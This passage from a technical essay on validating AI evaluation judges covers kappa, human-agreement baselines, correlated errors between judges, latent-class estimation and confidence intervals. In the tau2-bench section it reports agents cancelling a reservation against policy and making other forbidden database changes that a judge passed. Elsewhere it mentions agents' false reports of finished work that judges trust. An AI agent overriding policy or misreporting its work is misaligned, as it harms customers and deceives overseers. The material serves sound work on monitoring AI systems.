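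A judge's agreement with people can also exceed their agreement with each other. A judge that matched both people whenever they agreed would disagree with one of them only on the 10 responses where they differed, giving a raw agreement of 94.4%. A judge could contradict both people on five responses and still equal the human figure of 88.9%.

In a second study, pairs of people labelled 180 new responses, 20 for each of nine rules. The judge's overall κ was 0.65, somewhat lower than the 0.73 between people, and the results varied a lot by rule. The last column is calculated from the published percentages.

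| Behaviour the rule forbids | Person–person κ | Judge–person κ | Judge contradicted both people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 0.76 | 0.44 | 5 of 18 |
| Deferring to the user | 0.57 | 0.42 | 4 of 16 |
| Imitating human speech | 0.47 | 0.65 | 1 of 15 |
| Inventing personal details | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0 of 19 |

The judge's κ is low for both flattery and deference, and nearly the same. People mostly agreed with each other about flattery but had trouble agreeing about deference, so the rule itself is less likely to explain the judge's low κ on flattery. These values are rough because there were only 20 responses per rule, but a single pass mark for κ would ignore this difference in human agreement.

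### Replacing one person with the judge

Another way to compare a judge with human disagreement is to replace one expert on a panel with the judge and measure how agreement changes. *DeepSurvey* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes surveys of scientific literature. Experts and a judge each chose the better of two surveys or called a tie. Average κ was 0.65 between the judge and an expert, and 0.70 between two experts. Yang and colleagues then calculated Fleiss' kappa for the whole panel, before and after replacing one expert with the judge. As a control, they also replaced one expert with random labels.

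| Panel | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| All experts | 0.658 |
| One expert replaced by the judge | 0.640 |
| One expert replaced by random labels | 0.246 |

The control shows that a worthless judge would have been obvious on this panel, though it would be less obvious on a larger one. A panel of m people contains m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and each member belongs to m − 1 of them, so replacing one member affects 2/m of the pairs. If people agree at a κ of 0.66, random labels from one member would reduce the panel's κ to about 0.22 on a panel of three, but only to about 0.53 on a panel of ten. The pairwise figures of 0.65 and 0.70 do not have this problem, so they are better for comparing studies.

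### The alternative annotator test

Neither study had a rule for how close to human agreement is close enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer one. At least three people label the same cases, usually 50 to 100 of them, and the judge labels them too. The test then has five steps:

1. Leave one person out.
2. For each case, find the share of the remaining people who gave the same label as the judge, and the share who gave the same label as the person left out. Whichever has the higher share is closer to the group.
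3. Calculate how often the judge was at least as close as the person, and how often the person was at least as close as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. Subtract a margin, ε, from the person's figure, because human labels cost more. The judge wins if its own figure is significantly higher than what remains.
5. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

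Suppose Ana is one of three experts who labelled 100 transcripts. The judge's labels are closer to the other two experts' labels on 12 transcripts, Ana's are closer on 18, and the two tie on 70. Counting ties for both, the judge scores 82% and Ana scores 88%. Calderon and colleagues suggest subtracting a margin of 0.2 for experts, which gives a threshold of 68%, and the judge wins easily. For crowdworkers they suggest 0.1, which would raise the threshold to 78%. The judge would then lose, because a four-point lead on 100 transcripts is not significant.

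Leaving each person out of the majority they are compared with prevents an unfair comparison. If three people and a judge are each right on 80% of yes-or-no cases and make independent errors, each person matches the majority of the three on 84% of cases, but the judge matches it on only 74%. The people score higher because each helped decide the majority.

Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models that are now out of date. At least one model passed on nine of the datasets, but often only for part of the task. On photographs of skin lesions, every model passed on questions about colour but did poorly on questions about shape.

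The verdict depends heavily on the margin, ε. Calderon and colleagues varied it for four of the models and found that with ε above 0.3, nearly all of them passed on nearly every dataset, while below 0.05 nearly all failed. The suggested values also give a judge the most leeway when it is compared with experts, because experts are expensive and reliable. A team that wants to replace expert safety reviewers might want to allow less leeway, since a missed violation may cost more than the reviewers do. Calderon and colleagues accept that the cost of mistakes can justify choosing another ε.

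### When the labels are uneven

The basic test does not correct for chance agreement, so a judge that favours the common label can do well on it. Calderon and colleagues found this in a dataset of summaries, where people gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. The small model Mistral 7B had the best overall result of any judge on the dataset, although its scores correlated with people's at only 0.12. It was the only model that gave the top score about as often as people did.

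The problem is serious for rare violations. Suppose 5% of transcripts contain a violation, and three people each catch 90% of violations and clear 95% of clean transcripts. When one person is left out, a judge that never flags anything will agree with the other two more closely than that person does on about 4.3% of transcripts, and less closely on about 3.7%. The judge narrowly beats all three people even without a margin, and with the smallest recommended margin it would usually pass a test on 100 transcripts. Calderon and colleagues propose giving cases with rare labels more weight, which is advisable when testing a judge on rare behaviour.

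A successor test, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), would reject this judge. Its authors mainly wanted to avoid requiring the same people to label every case. The test draws three human labels for each case, replaces one at random with the judge's, and compares the Krippendorff's alpha of the mixed labels with that of the human labels. By default, the judge passes if alpha falls by significantly less than 10% of the human disagreement (1 − alpha). In the example above, the people's alpha is 0.41, so the permitted fall is about 0.06. Substituting labels from the judge that never flags lowers alpha to 0.18.

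Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 95 if each model used the prompt that suited it best. The higher figure favors the models, because each had up to five chances to pass, one per prompt. Results depended more on the dataset than on the model. Every model passed on one set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on four other datasets.

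### Cases with more than one reasonable label

All these comparisons assume that each person's label expresses what that person thinks. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) points out that this assumption fails when a case has more than one reasonable label, which the paper calls indeterminacy. For example, whether a comment is toxic may depend on the culture it comes from. Someone who considers both "yes" and "no" reasonable still has to pick one if the form offers no other option.

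An invented example shows how this can lead to the wrong choice of judge. Of 100 comments, 20 are clearly toxic, 60 are clearly harmless and 20 could reasonably be called either. Most people call the ambiguous comments harmless when they have to choose, so the majority labels are 20 toxic and 80 harmless. Judge E labels all the ambiguous comments toxic and gets the rest right. Judge F labels the ambiguous comments harmless, as the majority does, but labels 10 clearly harmless ones toxic.

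| | Judge E | Judge F |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement with the majority | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| κ | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Youden's J | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Labels that nobody could reasonably defend | 0 | 10 |

F looks better on raw agreement, κ and J, but all of its mistakes are real ones and none of E's are.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend collecting response sets instead, in which raters select every answer they consider reasonable. Adding a "maybe" option also works if raters always use it when both answers seem reasonable. Someone then has to set a policy for the ambiguous cases. If a filter should remove anything that could reasonably count as toxic, E makes the right decision on all 100 comments and F on 70. If it should remove only what is clearly toxic, F is right on 90 and E on 80. Forced choices hide this policy decision by leaving it to raters' habits when they are torn.

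Those habits also make forced answers hard to interpret. Guerdan and colleagues model them as the product of what raters think, how often their attention lapses, and how they choose when several answers seem reasonable. Suppose half the raters accept only "no" for a comment and half accept both answers. If the second half choose "yes" 20% of the time, 10% of all forced answers will be "yes", and if they choose it 80% of the time, 40% will be. The raters' views are the same in both cases, and nobody can recover them from the forced answers without knowing how the raters choose.

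Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial language models rate the toxicity of another system's outputs, using the Civil Comments dataset. They compared how well each judge would do its eventual job, such as deciding which outputs to block or estimating how many are toxic. Common validation methods selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one the researchers selected by allowing for several reasonable answers.

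That is a large gap, but it comes from five judges and one question known to be subjective. It should shrink when few cases are ambiguous or when judges and people resolve the ambiguous ones in the same way. The model also assumes that all raters are equally error-prone and choose between acceptable answers in the same way, which is probably not quite true. The basic point does not depend on these assumptions, and it also applies to the human benchmark, because two people who both accept "yes" and "no" and pick one at random will disagree half the time even though they hold the same view.

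### A hard case: judging research proposals

Human agreement matters most when there is no answer key at all. Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether language models can choose the better of two AI safety proposals. On 92 pairs, the best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. If each option is the right answer half the time, and the model and the people choose each option equally often, expected agreement is 0.50:

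Model: κ = (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.20

People: κ = (0.77 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.54

The model fell 40 points short of perfect agreement and 17 points short of the human figure. The comparison with humans is a fairer measure of the judge, but the result is still bad, because the model's score was only about 37% of the way from guessing to human performance. The difficulty of the task explains why nobody scores close to 100%, but it does not explain the gap between the model and people.

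Newer models have not closed that gap. In November 2026, Sarah Wang reran the test with three of them. Two scored near chance, and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below chance, which corresponds to a negative κ. The rerun also casts some doubt on the earlier 60%. That score is about 55 correct pairs, compared with an average of 46 for random guessing, and it was the highest of several models' scores, so luck may have contributed.

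A future model that reached 77% would be as good as a person at predicting what experts prefer. It would still disagree with them on nearly a quarter of the pairs, and nobody would know which proposals would have led to better research.

### Majority votes and adjudicated labels

Critics of using human agreement as the standard object that a label settled by several people can be more accurate than any one person's. If three people are each right on 80% of evenly split yes-or-no cases and their errors are independent, their κ with one another is only 0.36, but their majority is right on about 90% of cases. An evaluator as accurate as one person would meet the human standard, but using it in place of the majority would roughly double the error rate, from about 10% to 20%.

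How reviewers settle their disagreements also matters, especially for violations that are easy to overlook. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 40% chance of noticing a forbidden command buried in a long transcript. A majority vote catches it only if at least two of them notice it, and the chance of that is 35%, lower than for a single reviewer. An adjudicator who checks every flag, and recognises the violation once someone has pointed it out, will catch it 78% of the time. Majority voting helps when each reviewer is usually right, while adjudication can also help when only one reviewer notices a violation.

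Adjudication is less convincing when people have seen the same thing and judge it differently. Calderon and colleagues note that the person who recognises offensive language is often a lone dissenter from an underrepresented group. An adjudicator from outside that group may just add another vote to the majority. Comparing a judge with pooled labels has the same weakness. Omar and colleagues found four models that passed their test on a set of conversations rated for safety when everyone's labels were combined. When they tested 13 demographic groups separately, only one of the four passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latinx raters.

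Supporters of comparing the judge with human disagreement can answer most of these objections by choosing a human standard that fits the decision. If a team would otherwise have one person review each transcript, one person is the right standard for the judge. If it would otherwise pay for two reviewers and an adjudicator, the judge should match the adjudicated labels about as well as a reviewer who took no part in producing them. Calderon and colleagues describe a similar design for teams with only one trusted expert, which compares how well the judge and less qualified people match the expert's labels. They admit that the judge will look good if those people are bad enough at the task.

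### Vague criteria and shared mistakes

Every version of this comparison has that weakness. Careless labellers or vague criteria reduce human agreement, which lowers the standard the judge has to meet. In the simulations by Omar and colleagues, a judge that labelled at random sometimes passed when the human labellers' alpha was below 0.1. They advise against running the test unless alpha is at least 0.2. Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report human agreement and, if it is low, to label more cases and use a margin below 0.1.

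These safeguards catch the extreme cases but do little about a rubric so loose that people reach a κ of only 0.30 when a better one would have taken them to 0.70. A judge at 0.30 could then be called as reliable as a human. Supporters reply that this is a reason to publish the human figure, because readers who see only the judge's 0.30 will probably blame the judge without knowing that people could not apply the criteria consistently either.

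But the human agreement figure does not show why people disagreed. They may have been careless, the criteria may have been vague, or the cases may have had two reasonable answers. κ can also be low because some labels are rare, even when the people are skilled. Collecting response sets for some cases would at least show how much of the disagreement comes from cases with two reasonable answers.

High human agreement can also mislead, because people can agree on a mistake. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect errors that the judge shares with the people it is compared with. They did check the test against known answers on one dataset, CIFAR-10H, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles. People were right about 94% of the time. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the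 36 that were less accurate.

This is good evidence that the test works when people are usually right, but we can infer little from it about tasks on which most people make the same error, such as trusting an AI agent's confident but false report that it finished a job. A judge that noticed the falsehood would be further from the group than anyone who missed it, and the test would penalize the judge for its correct labels.

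## Whether agreement between evaluators shows that they are right

In the invented run of 50 transcripts, judges A and B agree with each other more often than either agrees with the reference. They gave the same label to 46 transcripts, flagging 15 and clearing 31. Each judge flagged 17, so expected agreement is 0.34 × 0.34 + 0.66 × 0.66 = 0.551, and the κ between them is (0.92 − 0.551) / (1 − 0.551) = 0.82, which is "almost perfect" on the Landis and Koch scale. Against the reference, A's κ is 0.615 and B's is 0.53.

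Sorting the transcripts by which judge was right explains the difference:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 38 | 3 | 41 |
| A wrong | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Total | 39 | 11 | 50 |

A and B share five misses and three false alarms, so eight of their 46 matching labels are wrong. If they had made their errors independently, they would have shared only two or three on average and agreed on about 35 transcripts, for a κ of 0.33. They agree on 11 more because their errors fall on the same transcripts.

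For yes-or-no labels, the number of errors and the number of disagreements are linked exactly:

A's errors + B's errors = disagreements + 2 × shared errors

9 + 11 = 4 + 2 × 8

Without reference labels, a researcher can count the four disagreements but not the eight shared errors. Each disagreement proves that one of the judges is wrong, but both could be wrong on any number of the items they agree on.

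### Reliability and validity

An instrument is reliable if repeating the measurement gives the same result, and valid if the result reflects what the instrument is meant to measure. Agreement between A and B is evidence of reliability, and so is agreement between a judge's first and second readings of the same transcript. Agreement with the reference is evidence of validity, provided the reference is right.

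People who prefer error rates therefore see little value in a κ between two judges. Supporters of κ can answer that validity requires some reliability. If two evaluators disagree on 40% of yes-or-no cases, one of them is wrong in each of those cases, so their error rates must average at least 20%. A team can discover this before paying for any reference labels. Low agreement is thus much stronger evidence against a pair of evaluators than high agreement is in their favour.

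### The tau2-bench study

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, measured both properties on the same material. It comes from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent talks to a simulated customer and can change records in a database, subject to a written company policy. Im ran two OpenAI models on 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks, three times each under four settings of the agent's safeguards, which produced 2,160 episodes. Four evaluators scored every episode:

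- The benchmark's own scoring compares the final database and the required actions with a stored correct answer.
- A judge, GPT-4.1-mini, reads the transcript and passes or fails the episode. It sees neither the correct answer nor the policy.
- The same judge does this again with the policy in its prompt.
- A simple rule checks whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent made one. It uses no language model, but someone has to specify in advance which tasks call for a change.

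The judge read each episode twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. The benchmark scored 1,007 episodes as failures, and the judge passed 929 of them. The published counts imply a κ of about 0.07 between the judge and the benchmark, compared with roughly 0.8 between the judge's two readings.

These figures alone don't show which evaluator was wrong, so two people labelled 120 of the episodes without seeing any evaluator's verdict or the stored answers. For each episode, they judged whether the agent handled the task correctly, whether it followed the policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it unchanged. They then settled their disagreements to produce reference labels. The results are weighted to represent all 2,160 episodes.

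| Evaluator | Agreement on task | Agreement on policy | Agreement on database decision | Task wrongly passed | Task wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scoring | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% | 7.0% | 11.2% |
| Judge | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% | 39.9% | 1.8% |
| Simple rule | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% | 21.6% | 1.9% |

The last two columns are shares of all episodes. Adding the policy to the judge's prompt changed its results very little.

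The judge agreed with people on task correctness in 58.4% of episodes, and nearly all of its errors were passes. People judged that the agent had handled 56.8% of episodes correctly, so a judge that passed everything would have scored almost as well. The other 43.2% were failures, and the judge passed about 92% of them. Its best score, 67.2% on policy, was lower than the 68.8% it would have scored by answering "compliant" every time.

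A single agreement figure would also have hidden the most serious errors. In 11 of the labelled episodes, the agent changed the database when it should have refused. In one, an airline customer asked to cancel a reservation that the policy did not allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway, and the conversation ended politely. The judge passed all 11 episodes, while the benchmark's scoring and the simple rule failed all 11.

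The rule's perfect score here is weaker evidence than it appears, because Im counted an episode among the 11 only if the agent had made a change that the task did not call for, which is exactly what the rule checks for. A fairer test is the full set of 53 episodes in which people thought the database decision was wrong. The benchmark's scoring caught 40 of them, the rule 24 and the judge 8. In most of the episodes the rule missed, the task did call for the change, but the agent made it with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

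A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, did better. Given the full transcripts but no policy, it agreed with people on 73.7% of tasks, close to the rule's 76.6%. But Sol wrongly passed 13.1% of tasks and wrongly failed 13.2%, whereas the rule rarely failed a good episode. Sol also passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes. A team that wants to catch bad episodes and a team that wants to avoid rejecting good ones could reasonably choose different evaluators, and the agreement scores would not help either team decide.

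The human labels, which came from Im and a colleague, have limits too. The κ between the two labellers was 0.69 on task correctness and 0.48 on the database decision, but only 0.31 on policy even after a second round of labelling, so the policy column can't support a ranking. The main results on the other two questions held when Im dropped every label they had disagreed on.

### Why repeatable verdicts can be wrong

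Repeating a judgement does not remove a bias that affects every attempt. Norman and colleagues tested 16 judges for repeatability and for position bias, a tendency to prefer whichever answer appears in a particular place. Two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a repeatability of at least 0.95 but a strong position bias. The researchers showed each pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge should choose each position half the time. Qwen's rate differed from half by 19.2 percentage points and Gemini's by 12.5. If Qwen called no ties, it must have changed its preferred answer in at least 38% of pairs when the order was reversed.

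High repeatability was also easy to achieve in this test. Norman and colleagues set every judge's randomness to zero, so a second run mostly repeated the same calculation.

A judge can also be insensitive to what it should measure. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited scientific claims in two ways. Some edits changed only the format, style or word order, so the verdict should have stayed the same. Others made the claim go further than its evidence, for example by deleting "may" or extending a result to a wider population. Three people confirmed which edits had changed what the claim asserted. Seven judges then scored the original and edited claims, and the researchers set each judge's threshold so it kept its verdict on at least 90% of the edits of the first kind.

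On average, the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best on the edits that mattered, changing its verdict on 56.1%, while Llama 4 Scout changed its verdict on 9.3%. The judges changed their verdict least often when the edit deleted a hedge such as "may" (21.0%). These figures probably understate what the judges noticed, since some may have seen a change but thought it too small to alter the verdict. Testing only on harmless edits would have made all seven judges look good, but a judge that gives every claim the same verdict would score 100% on that test.

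The paper also gives a reason for caution about agreement with reference labels. In four public benchmarks that pair a better answer with a worse one, a program that used only surface features such as length and punctuation picked the preferred answer 55% to 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It scored highest, at 67%, on the human votes in MT-Bench. Part of a judge's agreement with those votes could therefore come from favoring certain surface features. People may also genuinely prefer answers with those features, and the paper's results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

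Some reliability statistics give little information about the judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against checklists of ten points. Zhu then calculated KR-20, a coefficient for how consistently the items of a test rank the people who take it. It was 0.522 for the judge's marks and 0.523 for the correct marks, so the low value does not show that the judge marked unreliably. The judge did credit 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer, but KR-20 does not reveal that error, because it depends heavily on how much the answers vary in quality.

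### Estimating error rates without a reference

Agreement says much more about accuracy if evaluators make their errors independently. Suppose two judges each have the same chance p of being wrong on every transcript, and neither's errors depend on the other's. They disagree when exactly one is wrong, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). A and B disagree on 8% of transcripts, so

2p(1 − p) = 0.08, which gives p = 0.042

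(The other solution, 0.958, would mean both judges are nearly always wrong.) On this reasoning, each judge is wrong on about 4% of transcripts, but measured against the reference labels, A is wrong on 18% and B on 22%.

Latent-class models generalize this calculation by treating the true label as an unobserved, or latent, class. They are most appealing when nobody has a trustworthy reference. Walter and Irwig, who reviewed such methods in medicine, point out that it is tempting to assume a senior clinician is always right, and that this assumption biases the estimated error rates of everyone else.

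Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often individual clinicians made errors in patient records when nobody knew the patient's true response. The method works in a loop:

1. Start with a provisional label for each case, such as the majority vote.
2. Treat those labels as correct, and estimate how common each label is and how often each evaluator confuses one label with another.
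3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability of each label for every case, giving more weight to evaluators who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the results stop changing.

With yes-or-no labels, three evaluators are enough in principle to estimate the model's seven unknowns, which are three sensitivities, three specificities and the prevalence. The evaluators' votes can form eight patterns, whose shares must add up to 1, so the data provide seven independent numbers.

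Two evaluators supply only three numbers, which are too few to estimate five unknowns. *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) solves this by applying both tests to two populations with different prevalences. The second population adds three numbers but only one unknown, its own prevalence, so there are six of each. The method assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations. A team could try this with two judges and two batches of transcripts, one from a model that often breaks a rule and one from a model that rarely does. This is risky because a judge's error rates can change with the model it evaluates, as Fiedler found.

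Both methods also assume conditional independence, which means that once the true label is known, learning that one evaluator made a mistake doesn't change the chance that another did. Hard cases can break this assumption even if the evaluators have nothing else in common. For example, a violation buried in a long log is easy for every evaluator to miss, so if one evaluator missed a violation, the others are more likely to have missed it too.

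A and B show how much damage this can do. Suppose they label a second batch in which only 10% of transcripts are violations, and they make the same errors at the same rates, including the shared ones. Solving the Hui–Walter equations for the two batches gives:

| | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A's sensitivity | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| A's specificity | 0.90 | 1.02 |
| B's sensitivity | 0.65 | 0.85 |
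| B's specificity | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Prevalence, first batch | 40% | 38% |
| Prevalence, second batch | 10% | 19% |

The model treats shared mistakes as correct answers, so both judges look much better than they are. A careful reader would notice that a specificity above 1 is impossible, but software that keeps estimates between 0 and 1 would report it as 1.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

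Evaluators built on similar models are especially likely to violate conditional independence. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) attributes the dependence to shared training data, architectures and prompt templates. Several recent studies have tried to measure this dependence.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Matches were more common between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a higher figure, 87%, for legal questions. In that study, a majority vote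 of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

Some of this overlap probably comes from the questions, since even dissimilar models tend to pick the same plausible wrong option. Whatever the cause, a second judge will not catch the mistakes it shares with the first.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect on panels of judges. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference was the majority label of 100 people. Errors had an average correlation of 0.391 between judges, and Kohli converted this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

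9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs and the best single judge on 71.8%. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs, and they were wrong on 9.1% of them. Kohli calculates that about 0.02% of these unanimous labels would have been wrong if the judges had voted independently. The Dawid–Skene method was right on 70.7% of the pairs, slightly worse than a simple majority vote, but it did slightly better than majority vote on another dataset.

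Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so some of the judges' supposed errors may be defensible readings. But this ambiguity doesn't explain most of the effect. The nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on the pairs where at least 80% of people chose the same label, and 1.99 on questions from RewardBench, which have fixed answers.

Repeated ratings from one model cannot replace ratings from a panel. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings by the same model carried only as much information as one or two independent ratings. A standard latent-class model that treated the repeated ratings as independent underestimated error rates.

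Choosing judges from different developers is an obvious remedy, but it may not help much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why with a formula for how often two evaluators are both wrong. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then:

share both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

For the violations that both A and B miss, the first term is 0.30 × 0.35 = 0.105. The correlation is 0.66, so the second term is about 0.145. The total is 0.25, which means both judges miss 5 of the 20 violations. Replacing B with a judge whose errors are less correlated with A's reduces only the second term, and the first term grows if the new judge misses more violations than B.

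Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. With one type of classifier, errors correlated at 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With the other type of classifier, it was slightly higher. A developer's name is therefore a poor guide to whether two judges will make different mistakes, though the results do not show that diversity is useless.

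### What remains possible without independence

Some shared errors can be found without reference labels. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and if two models accept both, they share an error. Across three datasets, typically between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their written answers were false. The contradictions alone were enough to prove that at least 2% to 11% were false.

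A team could do something similar by asking each judge in separate prompts whether the agent broke a rule and whether it kept every rule. This would not catch two judges that consistently accepted a false report, because each judge's two answers would not contradict each other.

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves that if judges' errors can depend on each other in any way, a panel's votes are compatible with any prevalence of violations from 0% to 100%, however many judges vote. This is because the votes alone can't rule out that they are unrelated to the truth, with every pattern of votes equally common among violations and clean transcripts. Assuming that violations attract at least as many flags as clean transcripts doesn't help, because the two could still attract equally many.

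What does help is outside evidence about accuracy. Suppose a calibration run has established that judge A's sensitivity is at least 0.70 and its specificity at least 0.90. If A flags 34% of a new batch, the prevalence must lie between two limits:

(0.34 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.90 = 27%

0.34 / 0.70 = 49%

These limits hold regardless of how A's errors relate to any other judge's. They give a range, rather than the single figure of 40% from the Rogan–Gladen correction, because they use only minimum values for A's accuracy. Establishing those minimums still requires enough reference labels to be confident that A's true accuracy on the new batch is at least that high.

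## How much a small calibration set can establish

Minimum values for a judge's accuracy have to come from reference labels, and people disagree about how many are needed. Chrome for Developers works with a few dozen cases and uses 15 to 20 unseen ones for the final test. Others think a set of that size can expose a very bad judge but cannot show that a judge is good. *ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark of help that goes beyond what the user asked for, had about four human-checked items for each combination of model and situation. The paper describes this as too few to estimate κ for any single model and claims only that its judge is good enough for comparing overall pass rates.

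It takes fewer cases to reject an automated judge than to approve one. Experts downgraded more than 70% of the petunia answers they regraded, so a small sample was enough to show that the judge was too lenient. If they had agreed with every grade in that sample, the judge could still have made many errors on the answers they did not see.

### The standard error of kappa

If the researchers in the invented run had drawn a different 50 transcripts, judge A's κ would have come out higher or lower than 0.615. The standard error estimates how far κ typically moves from one such sample to another. The simplest formula is

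standard error of κ = √[p(1 − p) / (n(1 − e)²)]

where p is raw agreement, e is expected agreement and n is the number of cases. For judge A:

√[0.82 × 0.18 / (50 × 0.468²)] = 0.116

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which gives 0.39 to 0.84. On Landis and Koch's scale, that range runs from "fair" through "moderate" and "substantial" to "almost perfect". Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, point out that proving substantial agreement requires the lower limit, not just the estimate, to be above 0.6. Judge A's lower limit of 0.39 is well below that.

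The formula also shows why κ is less certain when one label dominates. The standard error of κ is the standard error of raw agreement, √[p(1 − p)/n], divided by 1 − e, which is small when expected agreement is high. Jarmak's two raters labelled 100 items, twice as many as judge A, but their expected agreement was 0.82, so their κ of 0.44 has a wider interval than A's, from 0.12 to 0.77.

Adding cases narrows the interval slowly, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. With 200 transcripts and the same rates, A's interval would be 0.50 to 0.73. Narrowing it to 0.05 on either side of the estimate would take about 1,000 transcripts.

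When two judges label the same transcripts, only those on which exactly one judge is right help to rank them. A has a higher κ than B, but there were only four such transcripts, and A was right on three. If the judges were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen 62.5% of the time. Even if one judge were right on every such transcript, there would have to be at least six of them for a two-sided test at the 5% level to favour that judge.

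### When the formula fails

The simple formula for kappa's standard error treats expected agreement as known, although it is estimated from the same sample. This matters little for judge A, because a longer formula that accounts for that estimation gives a standard error of 0.115. A more serious problem arises when one label is rare or agreement is close to perfect.

The two veterinary eye specialists had a κ of 0.18 on 60 left eyes. The formula gives an interval from −0.39 to 0.75, but they said "no" so rarely that their κ could not have been below about −0.06, even if they had never said it about the same eye. The symmetric interval describes the uncertainty poorly because most of its lower half is below that minimum.

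With perfect agreement, p(1 − p) is zero and so is the standard error, even though 20 matching labels don't prove that the judge never errs. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports the same fault in error bars on benchmark scores. These usually rely on the central limit theorem, by which averages of large samples follow a bell curve. On a benchmark of 20 questions about tool use, some of the intervals had no width and others extended beyond 0% or 100%. In simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and they contained it less often with fewer questions.

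Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which for a proportion p is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 20 matches out of 20, the interval runs from 0.84 to 1. Substituting the two limits for raw agreement in the κ formula gives an approximate interval for κ, if expected agreement is again treated as known. For judge A, this interval is 0.34 to 0.79, a little lower than the one from the simple formula.

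### The bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty by resampling the calibration set. The version that Zapf and colleagues used has four steps:

1. Draw n cases at random from the n in the set, putting each back before drawing the next. Some cases will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep all the labels for a case together, and calculate κ for the new sample.
3. Repeat this many times (1,000 in their study) and sort the results.
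4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining values span the 95% interval.

The result is close to the formula's for judge A but more informative for the left eyes. The specialists agreed on "no" for only one eye, and more than a third of the resamples would leave that eye out and have a κ of zero or less. Others would include it two or three times and have a much higher κ. The spread shows how much κ depends on one dog.

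Zapf and colleagues tested bootstrap confidence intervals in 81 simulated settings with 50 to 200 cases and at least three raters. The intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time, and came closest with 200 cases. Intervals from the usual formula for Fleiss' kappa did much worse, even with 1,000 cases, because the formula's standard error is only suitable for testing whether agreement is zero.

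Arawjo, however, strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 cases, having found them too narrow for almost every kind of evaluation data. Arawjo tested average scores and differences between them rather than κ, so the two findings do not directly conflict. But Zapf and colleagues also found lower coverage with three raters than with five or ten, so coverage may be lower still with the two sets of labels in a calibration run. A bootstrap interval for κ from 50 cases is worth reporting, though it is probably somewhat too narrow.

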